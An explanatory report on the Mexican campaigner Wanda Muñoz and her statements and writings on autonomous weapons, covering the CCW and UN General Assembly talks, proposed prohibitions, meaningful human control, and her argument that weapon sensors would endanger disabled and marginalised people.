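# Wanda Muñoz's statements at the CCW and the UN General Assembly on killer robots

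## Who is Wanda Muñoz, and how do campaigners speak in the UN talks?

Wanda Muñoz is a Mexican consultant on disability rights, assistance to victims of war, and humanitarian disarmament, the branch of arms control that focuses on the harm weapons do to people. She campaigns for an international treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners call those that work without meaningful human control "killer robots". Muñoz belongs to the Human Security Network in Latin America and the Caribbean (SEHLAC), a member of the international coalition Stop Killer Robots. Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva, at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in New York, at the UN General Assembly and its disarmament committee, the First Committee.

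### From landmine victims to autonomous weapons

Muñoz came to disarmament through her work with people injured by weapons. In *Meet Wanda Muñoz, Mexico*, an undated Nobel Women's Initiative interview evidently from 2020, she recalls starting out fifteen years earlier on projects that helped people with disabilities, particularly mine victims, obtain their rights. She says she turned to disarmament because the victims included women and children who had taken no part in any fighting. She worked on implementing the Mine Ban Treaty, then joined the campaign against cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area. She contributed to the victim assistance provisions of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which oblige states to provide survivors with medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support, and to help them back into social and economic life. She had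 therefore worked on treaty language before she took up autonomous weapons. She also helped develop a Latin American network of survivors of landmines and other explosive remnants of war, which began in 2019.

Muñoz began working on artificial intelligence in 2017, according to her profile in A+ Alliance's *Global Directory*. She started with autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought, and then moved on to AI and human rights more widely. In 2020 Mexico's foreign ministry nominated her as an independent expert to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, where she led the design of a research project on gender equality and diversity in AI. The nomination did not make her a Mexican diplomat, so Mexico's statements in the weapons talks are not hers.

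SEHLAC works through people in several countries. In *Los riesgos de las armas autónomas* ("The risks of autonomous weapons"), Muñoz and Díaz (2020) thank contributors from the network in Peru, El Salvador, Colombia and Chile, and Muñoz signs as a consultant for SEHLAC México. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights organisation, introduced María Pía Devoto as the network's coordinator when she addressed a meeting with Paraguayan officials. Stop Killer Robots, which has existed since 2013, is far larger. It represents more than 270 organisations in over 70 countries, according to its *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA meeting on autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

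### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. A person switches the system on, its sensors collect data (heat, radar echoes, images), and software compares the data with a stored description of a target. If the two match, the weapon fires. The person who activated it may know what kind of object it will attack and roughly where, but does not choose the particular target or the time of the attack.

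Mary Wareham put nearly the same test to the Geneva talks in March 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) describes such weapons as ones that "select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs". In her interview with the Nobel Women's Initiative, Muñoz defines them more narrowly, as weapons that can select a target and decide whether to attack "without any meaningful human control". A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, while its crew watches a small stretch of sea and can switch it off, is autonomous under Human Rights Watch's broader definition but might not be under hers. The difference matters for any treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, since only the broader definition leaves any to regulate.

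The wording was still in dispute in January 2026. The chair of the Geneva talks keeps a running draft of elements for a possible agreement, called the rolling text, and its first part describes the weapons an agreement would cover. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) broadly welcomed the description but, like many states, asked for the word "lethal" to be deleted. A weapon that wrecks vehicles or wounds people without killing them can be just as autonomous. Human Rights Watch also worried that the word "identify" could narrow the scope. If the rules covered only weapons that identify a target as well as select and engage it, a government could argue that they don't apply to a crude device that fires at anything of a certain size and temperature, because such a device identifies nothing.

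### Who gets the floor in Geneva

The CCW is a 1981 treaty framework for restricting particular conventional weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapons within it since 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the discussions since 2017, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recount in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Despite the group's name, most participants are government delegates. The group is open-ended, which in UN usage means any member state may take part.

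The GGE holds the detailed talks, but the CCW's member states set its mandate at their annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties. At the November 2019 meeting, which 91 countries attended, they gave the GGE ten days of talks in 2020 and ten to twenty in 2021, and asked it for "consensus recommendations" (Wareham and Kantack 2020, *Report on Activities*). Under consensus, a proposal passes only if no participating state formally objects.

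Campaigners attend both bodies but have no part in that decision. The official report on the GGE's 2022 session, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2022), lists non-governmental organisations among those that "participated in the work of the Group", alongside the European Union, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a UN research institute. Many campaigners register as one delegation. The 2019 participant list, UNODA (2019), puts people from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch under the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition's name at the time.

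Campaigners speak when the chair calls on them, which may be before, between or after states. On 27 March 2019 the chair heard states for most of the morning, then called on seven organisations in a row from 11:49 before returning to states with South Africa and Chile. SEHLAC spoke at 12:11 for two minutes and 37 seconds, according to the log in UN Office at Geneva's *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2019). On 26 August 2024 campaigners and the ICRC opened the afternoon, according to UN Office at Geneva's *2024 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2024). SEHLAC spoke at 15:36 for two minutes and 39 seconds, before Germany spoke as the first state. Russia spoke for almost 27 minutes later that afternoon. The UN Office at Geneva's log for the morning of 28 August lists only one campaigning organisation, Amnesty International,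 which spoke last, about two hours after the first state.

Campaigners have less chance to speak once delegates turn from debate to drafting. At the August 2018 session, many organisations spoke on the 29th, in the debate on what to do about the weapons. On the 30th and 31st, delegates went through the group's report, and every speaker on the report listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) represented a state. (Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, keeps the fullest public lists of who speaks.) Campaigners therefore do much of their work outside the formal debate. Wareham and Kantack report that during the November 2019 meeting, coalition members met delegates from dozens of countries and held a side event to present a paper on the elements of a treaty.

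### Statements and side events in New York

The First Committee is the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. All UN member states sit on it, and it meets each autumn. It can adopt resolutions by vote, and the full Assembly then votes on them. On 2 December 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

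A campaigner who "spoke at the First Committee" may have delivered a statement or spoken at a side event. A statement is part of the formal meeting. The chair gives an organisation the floor, and its representative addresses the delegations. A side event is a panel that a government or organisation arranges nearby, with its own speakers and audience. The coalition did both in October 2019. Marta Kosmyna delivered its statement on the 18th and urged states to start negotiating a ban. Three days later the coalition hosted a panel, which was not a formal proceeding even though its speakers included the UN's disarmament chief and the Nobel laureate Jody Williams.

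Two more examples come from Muñoz's own field, disability and disarmament. On 16 October 2024, the First Committee heard its first joint civil society statement on the subject. A side event on the same theme followed on 29 October at the ICRC's offices. Bolton (2024), who sat on the panel, summarises it in *Disability and Diplomacy*, written for a newsletter that campaigners publish. He does not name Muñoz among the speakers.

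The meeting in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025 was the two days of informal consultations that the General Assembly's resolution of December 2024 had called for, open to civil society as well as states. It was not a First Committee session. Nor was it a side event, for which the UN's page on the meeting, UNODA (2025), has a separate heading. According to Acheson (2025), in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, the consultations were meant to cover more topics than the GGE had and to include delegations that had no seat at the Geneva talks. Ninety-six states came, according to Stop Killer Robots' *UN General Assembly informal consultations in New York*. Organisations had to register in advance, and they spoke from the floor in the same debates as governments.

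### What Muñoz can be shown to have said

There is no known transcript of a speech by Muñoz in either forum. When sources name SEHLAC's representative in Geneva, it is usually Camilo Serna. He is the network's only delegate in Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation & Twitter Handles* (2017) and *Campaign Delegation* (2018), and in the list for November 2019. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2020) records that Devoto represented SEHLAC at the coalition's own meeting in Berlin in March 2019. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) and *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) give only "Mr." or "Ms." after SEHLAC's name, without naming the speaker.

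| Date | Forum or publication | Who spoke, attended or signed | Source | Muñoz? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–17 Nov 2017 | GGE, Geneva | Camilo Serna, SEHLAC delegate | Stop Killer Robots | No sign of her |
| 13 Apr 2018 | GGE, Geneva | Camilo Serna, for SEHLAC | Reaching Critical Will | No |
| 29 Aug 2018 | GGE, Geneva | Unnamed man, for SEHLAC | Reaching Critical Will | No |
| 27 Mar 2019 | GGE, Geneva | Unnamed man, for SEHLAC | Reaching Critical Will | No |
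| 13–15 Nov 2019 | CCW annual meeting, Geneva | Camilo Serna, SEHLAC delegate | Wareham and Kantack | No sign of her |
| Sept 2020 | Booklet, outside both forums | Muñoz, for SEHLAC México, with Mariana Díaz | Muñoz and Díaz | Yes, as co-author |
| About 2020 | Interview, outside both forums | Muñoz, as a SEHLAC member | Nobel Women's Initiative | Yes, her own words |
| 26 Aug 2024 | GGE, Geneva | Unnamed speaker, for SEHLAC | UN Office at Geneva | Unknown |
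| 12 May 2025 | Assembly consultations, New York: Secretary-General's report | Unnamed woman, for SEHLAC | Reaching Critical Will | Unknown |
| 13 May 2025 | Same: security | Unnamed man, for SEHLAC | Reaching Critical Will | No |
| 13 May 2025 | Same: ethics | Unnamed woman, for SEHLAC | Reaching Critical Will | Unknown |

Three of these interventions could be hers, but nothing ties her to any of them. The women who spoke in May 2025 could as easily have been Devoto or another member of the network. The August 2024 recording is online, and a listener who knows Muñoz's voice could probably tell whether she is the speaker. She may also have spoken on dates not in the table, for instance at a GGE session between 2020 and 2023, or on a side-event panel. Her A+ Alliance profile lists many bodies that have invited her onto panels, including the Mexican Senate, the Organization of American States,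 Austria's foreign ministry and the UN Security Council, but not the CCW or the First Committee. This is weak evidence at most that she did not speak there, because the list is selective and covers only panels, and a campaigner who speaks for her network in Geneva is not a panellist.

One ordinary reason for the gaps is that the Geneva logs identify speakers by country or organisation, never by name. Some meetings were also not broadcast. In August 2018 the coalition told its followers, in Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force* (2018), that neither the CCW meeting nor its side events had a live feed. Machine-made transcripts exist for New York, but UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 14th plenary meeting* (2025), for example, warns that it may contain errors and is not an official record. Attributions are most reliable when an organisation publishes a statement with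 the speaker's name. The coalition did so for Yanitra Kumaraguru's First Committee statement of 17 October 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) and Lauren Barnard's statement to the GGE on 4 March 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

Muñoz's signed texts and interviews are therefore the best evidence of her position. A statement by SEHLAC or the coalition is good evidence of what her side asked of states, and as a member she presumably agrees with most of it, but whoever drafted it chose the wording and priorities. The signed texts also give her more room to argue than SEHLAC's two timed turns in Geneva, which totalled just over five minutes.

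## What does she ask states to prohibit and regulate?

In 2020 Muñoz asked states to ban "fully autonomous weapons". In 2022 she co-signed a call for a treaty of prohibitions and regulations, the structure that Stop Killer Robots now campaigns for. The coalition wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to set binding rules for the rest.

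### From one ban to two prohibitions

Muñoz and Díaz call on Latin American and Caribbean states to prohibit "armas totalmente autónomas" (fully autonomous weapons) through a new treaty and national laws, so that people keep meaningful control over the use of force. Their wording closely follows the coalition's demand as the booklet reports it. The ban is narrower than it sounds, because they define autonomous weapons as narrowly as Muñoz does in her interview. A ship's missile defence system monitored by its crew would probably fall outside it, and they propose no rules for weapons the ban does not cover.

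By 2 November 2020, and possibly earlier, the coalition was asking for two prohibitions. In a statement of that date, Wareham (2020), then the campaign's coordinator, wanted to prohibit systems she called "unacceptable per se", such as those that use sensors to identify people and automatically apply force to them. She also wanted to prohibit systems that nobody can meaningfully control, for example because they are too complex for users to understand their effects. States were already moving in the same direction. According to *Areas of Alignment* (2021), Human Rights Watch's review of the proposals states made at the GGE's September 2020 meeting, those in favour of new law generally wanted a combination of prohibitions and regulations.

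These demands have changed little since. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) contains the same proposals, and at the meeting in New York in May 2025 the coalition asked for a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over all weapons, "ban systems that can't be properly controlled, and ban systems that target people" (Stop Killer Robots' *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025)). The coalition also calls this a "two-tier approach". The Red Cross has a similar position. ICRC (2026) calls for new binding rules against the most unacceptable autonomous weapons rather than a ban on all of them.

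Muñoz has adopted only part of the newer formula. *The risks of autonomous weapons* (Díaz Figueroa, Henao Orozco and colleagues, 2022), an article she wrote with three colleagues in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, asks for a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control "through prohibitions and regulations". Its conclusion does not specify which weapons states should prohibit. No known text by Muñoz alone contains the two prohibitions, so the explicit ban on systems that target people is the coalition's wording and cannot be shown to be hers. She came close to it in a February 2020 paper for the Mexican Senate, reproduced in the booklet, where she objected to a robot deciding from sensor data whether a person is a legitimate target.

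### What meaningful human control consists of

Both versions of the demand depend on meaningful human control, which states have not agreed how to define. In their statements, campaigners divide the concept into roughly four parts.

One requirement is that users understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do where they use it. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), the statement Lauren Barnard delivered to the GGE, treats this as a key component and ties it to whether a system is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Barnard doubted that simulations could establish this for complex systems. Muñoz had raised the related "black box" problem in her Senate paper, noting that if a weapon that relies on machine learning hits a civilian target, nobody may be able to find out why.

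Users must also be able to limit what the weapon attacks, where, and for how long. A commander who studies a valley at noon knows less about conditions there by evening, and even less about the next valley. In the same paper, Muñoz worried that greater autonomy would put people so far from the attack, in time and space, that automated processes would replace their decisions.

Someone must also be able to intervene, by calling off an attack or switching the system off. This is little use if the operator has only two seconds to act or trusts the machine too much to intervene. Barnard described this excessive trust, known as automation bias, as a threat to meaningful human control.

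The last part is that a person must be responsible for what the weapon does. Jennifer Menninger told the GGE in March 2026 that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control (Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026)). Responsibility therefore depends on the other parts, because it would be hard to blame an operator fairly for an attack they could neither foresee nor stop.

Human Rights Watch would begin a treaty with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, followed by the prohibitions.

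### How the rolling text compares

The GGE's rolling text uses a rival phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The text began in 2024 under a Dutch chair, whose mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026)). Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six full or partial versions between November 2024 and September 2025. States were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025 (Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025)).

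Campaigners can accept that control should vary with context, since a weapon used over open sea needs different limits from one used over a town. The difficulty is setting a minimum, because the word "meaningful" implies that some control is too weak to count, but a government could argue that a particular context calls for very little control.

The prohibitions differ more clearly. The 18 December version of CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) prohibits attacks on civilians with these weapons. It also commits states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer any that they cannot use in compliance with international humanitarian law, apart from a minimum number for training and countermeasures. This could allow weapons that target people, if they can be used lawfully. Before the GGE's March 2026 session, some participants asked for an explicit prohibition on such weapons, and for the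 return of earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

By 1 September 2026 the draft had become quite detailed. Bonnie Docherty, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged states to keep its paragraph on human control. That paragraph included:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command
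- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements
- assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

Other passages dealt with predictability and explainability. The draft therefore included most of what campaigners mean by meaningful human control, under another name. It did not ban targeting people. Docherty wanted such a ban but told states it could wait for treaty negotiations.

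She also pressed for a small change of wording so that "human" would modify both "judgment" and "control". Otherwise a government might count an automated safeguard as control. States agreed on a final text on 5 September, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate explained how the country reads that text and referred to "control and human judgment". If that follows the adopted wording, Docherty did not get the change she wanted. Türkiye added that these references create no new legal standards and do not require constant, direct human control.

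Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the final report understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* ("Killer robots without red lines"), reported for the Spanish newspaper *Público* that states had defined the weapons but weakened the control over them. The wording is not binding for now because the CCW's November conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

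### Sorting three weapons

Three hypothetical weapons show how the two approaches work: a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, a flying munition that searches 2 square kilometres for military vehicles for 20 minutes, and a drone that looks for people by their body heat. In a variation, the munition searches 100 square kilometres for 12 hours.

| Weapon and mission | Coalition's formula | Rolling text, December 2025 |
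|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles | Regulate | Permit, within existing law |
| Munition, 2 km² for 20 minutes | Regulate | Permit, within existing law |
| Same munition, 100 km² for 12 hours | Probably prohibit this use | Permit only if the user can still comply with the law |
| Drone seeking people by heat | Prohibit | No specific ban; prohibit if lawful use is impossible |

The gun is the easy case because it attacks objects, its crew can see the surrounding sea, and someone can switch it off. The munition on its short mission is acceptable under the coalition's formula if its operator has checked the area, knows which vehicles its sensors will match, and can call it off.

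The longer mission covers 50 times the area for 36 times as long, so the munition has 1,800 times as much opportunity to meet something unexpected. Suppose that a civilian lorry the sensors would mistake for a target enters each square kilometre once every 100 hours on average, and that the munition can watch its whole area throughout. On the short mission it would meet an average of 2 × ⅓ ÷ 100 such lorries, or about one in every 150 missions. On the long mission it would meet an average of 100 × 12 ÷ 100, or twelve per mission. By the end of the long mission, the operator's check before launch would also be 12 hours old.

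Neither the coalition's formula nor the December text sets a threshold in kilometres or hours, so it is a matter of judgement when the munition becomes unacceptable. Limits on area and duration would rule out the long mission and leave the short one legal, though both use the same hardware. A ban on the munition itself makes sense only if its users have no way to impose those limits.

The coalition would ban the drone even if it worked well, because a heat shape shows only that a warm body is present, not whether it belongs to a soldier, a farmer, or a soldier who has just surrendered.

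### Distinction and proportionality

In her interview with the Nobel Women's Initiative, Muñoz says it is impossible to program a machine to respect the principles of international humanitarian law, and her legal argument starts from this claim.

The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Muñoz describes the rule accurately enough as a ban on attacking civilians and places such as hospitals and schools.

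She is less precise about proportionality, which she explains in the interview as requiring an attack to be as small as possible for its military purpose. The actual rule prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Using the smallest bomb that will destroy a parked army lorry can still be disproportionate if a full school bus stands next to it, while a huge attack on an isolated base may be proportionate. Muñoz evidently knew the rule, since she states it correctly in her Senate paper. Her interview explanation is closer to the principle she lists there as military necessity, which is to do no more damage than defeating the enemy requires.

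Stated correctly, the argument supports Muñoz's case. Distinction depends partly on recognition, which better sensors and software can improve, but recognising a surrender or a civilian who has picked up a rifle also requires some understanding of what people are doing. Proportionality requires someone to weigh civilian lives against a military gain whose value no sensor can measure, since it depends on the commander's plan and can change within minutes.

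Still, "impossible" is too strong. The law binds the people who use a weapon, so they, rather than the weapon, must judge whether an attack is proportionate. The captain of the ship can make that judgment in advance because there is little to hit but missiles. The operator of the munition on its 12-hour mission cannot, without knowing which vehicles it will find or who will be near them. Muñoz's argument does not show that every weapon that selects its own targets is unlawful, but it is sound when it concerns what the user can foresee, and it then supports regulating some autonomous weapons and banning others.

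### The argument from dignity

Her moral argument, which doesn't depend on error rates, is that it is "unacceptable for a machine to decide, basically on its own", whether someone lives or dies, and that no robot, however advanced, can understand what it means to take a life. In the 2022 article, she and her co-authors ask what would become of compassion, shame and responsibility. They also ask why a society that delegates decisions about life to machines would not also delegate decisions about justice or health.

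Others have made the same argument. Human Rights Watch (2023) told a Latin American conference that a treaty should prohibit systems that target people, because such systems strip people of their dignity. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross", in a joint appeal quoted in *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Owuamanam (2026) repeats the idea in *The machines must not choose who dies*, on the ICRC's blog.

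One objection is that artillery shells don't recognise human beings either, but a person decides when and where to fire them. Landmines are a closer parallel, since whoever steps on one sets it off, and most states have banned them. But the case for that ban rested mainly on the harm mines do to civilians, so the precedent supports Muñoz's legal argument better than her moral one.

The coalition would regulate the munition, even though it may kill a tank crew whom nobody individually chose to attack, but would ban a drone that killed the same soldiers on foot. If the reason is dignity, it is hard to see why sitting in a tank should make a difference. Taken literally, Muñoz's statement of the principle would protect the crew too. The distinction makes more sense as a way to protect civilians, because sensors can tell a tank from a tractor more easily than a soldier from a farmer.

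### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States, among others, oppose a new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient, according to a March 2026 Reuters story carried by ThePrint. They have a point about the rolling text, because existing law already prohibits attacking civilians, with or without autonomous weapons, and using any weapon that cannot be used lawfully.

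Campaigners and sympathetic states answer that general rules leave too much undecided. Existing law requires the munition's operator to take precautions, for example, but doesn't limit how many hours the weapon may operate or how many square kilometres it may cover, so two careful armies could set very different limits. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* reports that Chile and Mexico argued for new rules to make sure that states fully observe the existing ones. The ICRC adds that clear rules would spare developers expensive redesigns and legal risk, and encourage common standards.

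Muñoz and Díaz put more weight on accountability. They argue that a soldier who makes an unlawful attack can face trial, while a weapon that chose its own target leaves a legal gap because the law is made for people, not robots. The 2022 article cites a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and for which the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues use it to argue that victims already rarely get justice and that autonomy would make matters worse. That is plausible, but people controlled the strike, so it also shows that human control does not guarantee accountability.

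The argument that existing law is enough is weaker against the proposed ban on targeting people. A drone that attacks only soldiers, in an area with no civilians, might satisfy distinction and proportionality, but campaigners would still want to prohibit it. Replying that current law permits the drone doesn't answer them, because that is their complaint. International humanitarian law also applies only in armed conflict, and Muñoz and Díaz expect these weapons to spread to policing and border patrols. Human rights law applies there, and Docherty asked for references to it in the September draft.

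Some governments have also called a treaty premature, including, according to Díaz Figueroa and colleagues, Australia, South Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia. They reply that the effects of remote warfare already show what to expect, and cite Yemen, where people lived in constant fear of drones. This evidence is more about weapons operated from a distance than about autonomy, and they concede that nobody can know whether those weapons were fully autonomous. The argument that a treaty is premature has since become much weaker, because countries now use weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

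### Could autonomy reduce harm to civilians?

A machine does not panic, tire or take revenge. It can also wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier would shoot, because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. States have raised both possible advantages of autonomy and concerns about it at the UN, and the UN Secretary-General's report *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2024) covers both.

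Muñoz and Díaz concede that autonomous weapons could reduce military deaths by keeping soldiers away from the fighting. But they write that civilians in the attacked country would face more danger, because no person would weigh the circumstances as the law requires. In her Senate paper, Muñoz adds that leaders may start wars more readily if they expect to lose fewer of their own troops. That would matter even if each attack were more accurate, because if civilian deaths per war halved but the number of wars doubled, the total would be the same.

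Muñoz also acknowledges that soldiers and police make mistakes. She replies that humans can judge a situation in ways nobody can program, and must be held accountable for their errors. But her own statistics give the other side some support. She reports that 215,005 civilians and 46,813 combatants died in the Colombian conflict between 1958 and 2018, so at least 82% of the dead were civilians. Almost all of those deaths happened under human control. The figures show how badly civilians need protection, but also that humans have set a low standard for machines to exceed.

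Whether autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a missile defence and a drone over a city. The coalition's proposal would allow the missile defence and could allow other weapons that attack objects under tight limits, but it would ban autonomous weapons that target people. If one of these banned weapons proved to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, campaigners would have to argue that a ban was right in principle despite the extra deaths, or that the wider dangers of spread, misuse and easier wars outweighed them. Muñoz has made both kinds of argument. Her statement that a robot cannot understand killing "no matter how advanced" commits her to a ban even if the wider dangers turned out to be small.

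## Why does she say these weapons would harm some people more than others?

Muñoz argues that a weapon could kill fewer civilians in total and still put some of them at far greater risk, because they move, look or react in ways its designers did not expect. This argument distinguishes her from most other campaigners. She makes it most fully in a 2022 article with Mariana Díaz Figueroa, Anderson Henao Orozco and Jesús Martínez, which focuses on people with disabilities. The 2020 booklet covers more groups and applies the argument to Latin America.

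### From sensor data to a wrongful attack

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues start from what the ICRC calls the "target profile", the stored description that a weapon compares with its sensor data. They expect this profile to reflect ableism, the assumption that certain typical features of body and mind are what make a life worth living. Its designers may therefore picture an ordinary civilian as somebody who walks upright at a normal speed and stops when told to.

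Their examples can be combined into one scenario. A deaf man on crutches approaches a checkpoint guarded by an autonomous weapon. Its sensors detect an unusual gait and a long, rigid object, which the software flags as a possible rifle. He doesn't hear the weapon's warning and keeps walking. The software treats this as a further sign of danger, and the weapon fires. In 2021, Gerard Quinn, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, questioned whether such weapons could judge if an assistive device made someone a threat.

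The article lists other ways to fail the test. A blind person can't see a light signal, a person with an intellectual disability may not understand an order, and a person with a psychosocial disability may shout or freeze. The article's fingerprint reader examples are less convincing because they apply to a checkpoint that verifies identity, but hardly to a munition that strikes from the air.

The evidence that such mistakes kill comes from human soldiers and police. In Cameroon, soldiers shot a 43-year-old man with intellectual and hearing impairments because he did not answer their questions. In Jerusalem, Israeli police shot dead an autistic Palestinian man, allegedly because he did not respond as they expected. A defender of autonomous weapons could cite the same cases as a reason to replace humans with machines. Muñoz and her co-authors reply that human prejudice does not justify building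 prejudice into machines. They also return to accountability, but their Colombian example weakens that argument, as the Kabul strike did. The Colombian army may have passed off up to 6,402 unlawful killings as combat deaths, and disabled people were among the victims. Yet by 2021 Colombia had recognised only eleven people as criminally responsible for war crimes.

Muñoz and Díaz had already given a better reply in the booklet by pointing to scale. A prejudiced soldier endangers the people at one checkpoint, but a fault in a target profile is present in every copy of the weapon.

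The authors admit that nobody has documented this bias in autonomous weapons, which no army had used on a large scale as of 2022. They infer it from civilian AI and call it "intellectually dishonest" to assume that military systems would be free of it. That inference is fair, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. They give no error rate for disabled people, and they point out that research on AI bias has mostly ignored disability.

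### The rights they invoke and what they recommend

The legal argument rests mainly on two articles of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Article 11 requires states to take all necessary measures to protect disabled people in situations of risk, including armed conflict. A government that deployed a weapon it knew misidentified wheelchairs would struggle to show that it had taken those measures. Article 4(3) requires states to consult disabled people closely, through their representative organisations, on decisions that concern them. This duty is more immediate because states can breach it during the talks, before anyone fires a weapon.

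The authors also cite the Fourth Geneva Convention, which gives the wounded, sick and infirm particular protection (Article 16) and forbids adverse distinction based, in particular, on race, religion or political opinion (Article 27). Article 27 doesn't mention disability, so they rely on the Special Rapporteur's view that the article is broad enough to include it.

Muñoz goes too far when she suggests that bias may make these weapons indiscriminate by nature, as landmines are. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot direct it at a military target or limit its effects. A higher error rate for one group is a serious defect, but it doesn't by itself meet that test.

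They mainly recommend a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, with disabled people and other marginalised groups taking part. Governments should include disabled people's organisations in their delegations and national consultations, pay for them to attend, and make the meetings accessible. The precedent is the cluster munitions treaty, which Muñoz worked on. Survivors lobbied for specific provisions in that treaty, including the duty to assist victims. One objection is that cluster munitions already had victims to consult. The paper's answer is that disabled people have a right to be heard on any decision that affects them, even if the weapon has not yet injured anyone.

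### The Latin American case

In the booklet, Muñoz and Díaz worry about police, border patrols and armed groups as much as about armies. They expect the region's security forces to buy or copy weapons developed in other countries. They fear for migrants at borders, citing reports of drones with facial recognition along Mexico's northern border and earlier calls to lay antipersonnel mines there. On armed groups, they quote the Mexican foreign minister's 2019 statement that 2.2% of the weapons sold in the United States end up in Mexico. That figure shows that a smuggling route exists. It is weaker evidence that criminals could keep a complex weapon working, although software is easier to copy than a rifle.

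The argument about women is that autonomous weapons would be one more tool for violence against them, because men would own most of the weapons. The evidence comes from ordinary guns. Between 2007 and 2018, the number of women shot dead in Mexico rose by 200% at home and by 500% in public. These figures show that the spread of weapons is dangerous, but not that autonomy would add to the danger.

For Indigenous and Afro-descendant people, much of the argument is about their shared exposure to violence and poor access to doctors and courts, rather than what a sensor detects. The booklet stresses that people belong to these groups because they identify with them, and that not all Afro-descendant people have dark skin. Between 2015 and mid-2019, 232 defenders of Indigenous territories were murdered, more than four a month. If the people already killing them obtained a new weapon, it would be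 dangerous even if its sensors worked equally well on everyone.

The booklet also mentions that young men in Rio de Janeiro are 24 times as likely as women to die from armed violence, but it doesn't develop the risk these weapons would pose to young men. Since most fighters are young men, many of the people a weapon mistook for fighters would probably be young men too.

### What the facial recognition figures measure

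In her paper for the Mexican Senate and in the booklet, Muñoz reports that facial recognition is wrong for 1% of light-skinned men, 19% of dark-skinned men and 35% of dark-skinned women. She cites a *New York Times* article about MIT Media Lab research.

The original research, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three Nordic countries. The software had to label each face male or female, not recognise the person. The highest error rates for any company's software were 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, 12.0% for darker-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Two of Muñoz's figures are correct after rounding, but the 19% is not. The nearest number in the study is 19.2 percentage points, the largest gap in error rates between darker and lighter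 faces with both sexes combined. The 2022 article gives the first and last figures correctly but still describes them as errors of recognition.

These results are for products on sale in spring 2017, and for a task that a weapon is unlikely to need. The booklet's other statistic is more relevant. It comes from a US study that found up to a hundred times as many errors for dark-skinned or Asian men as for white men. This is evidently the 2019 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises its result as "orders-of-magnitude differences" in false positives between groups.

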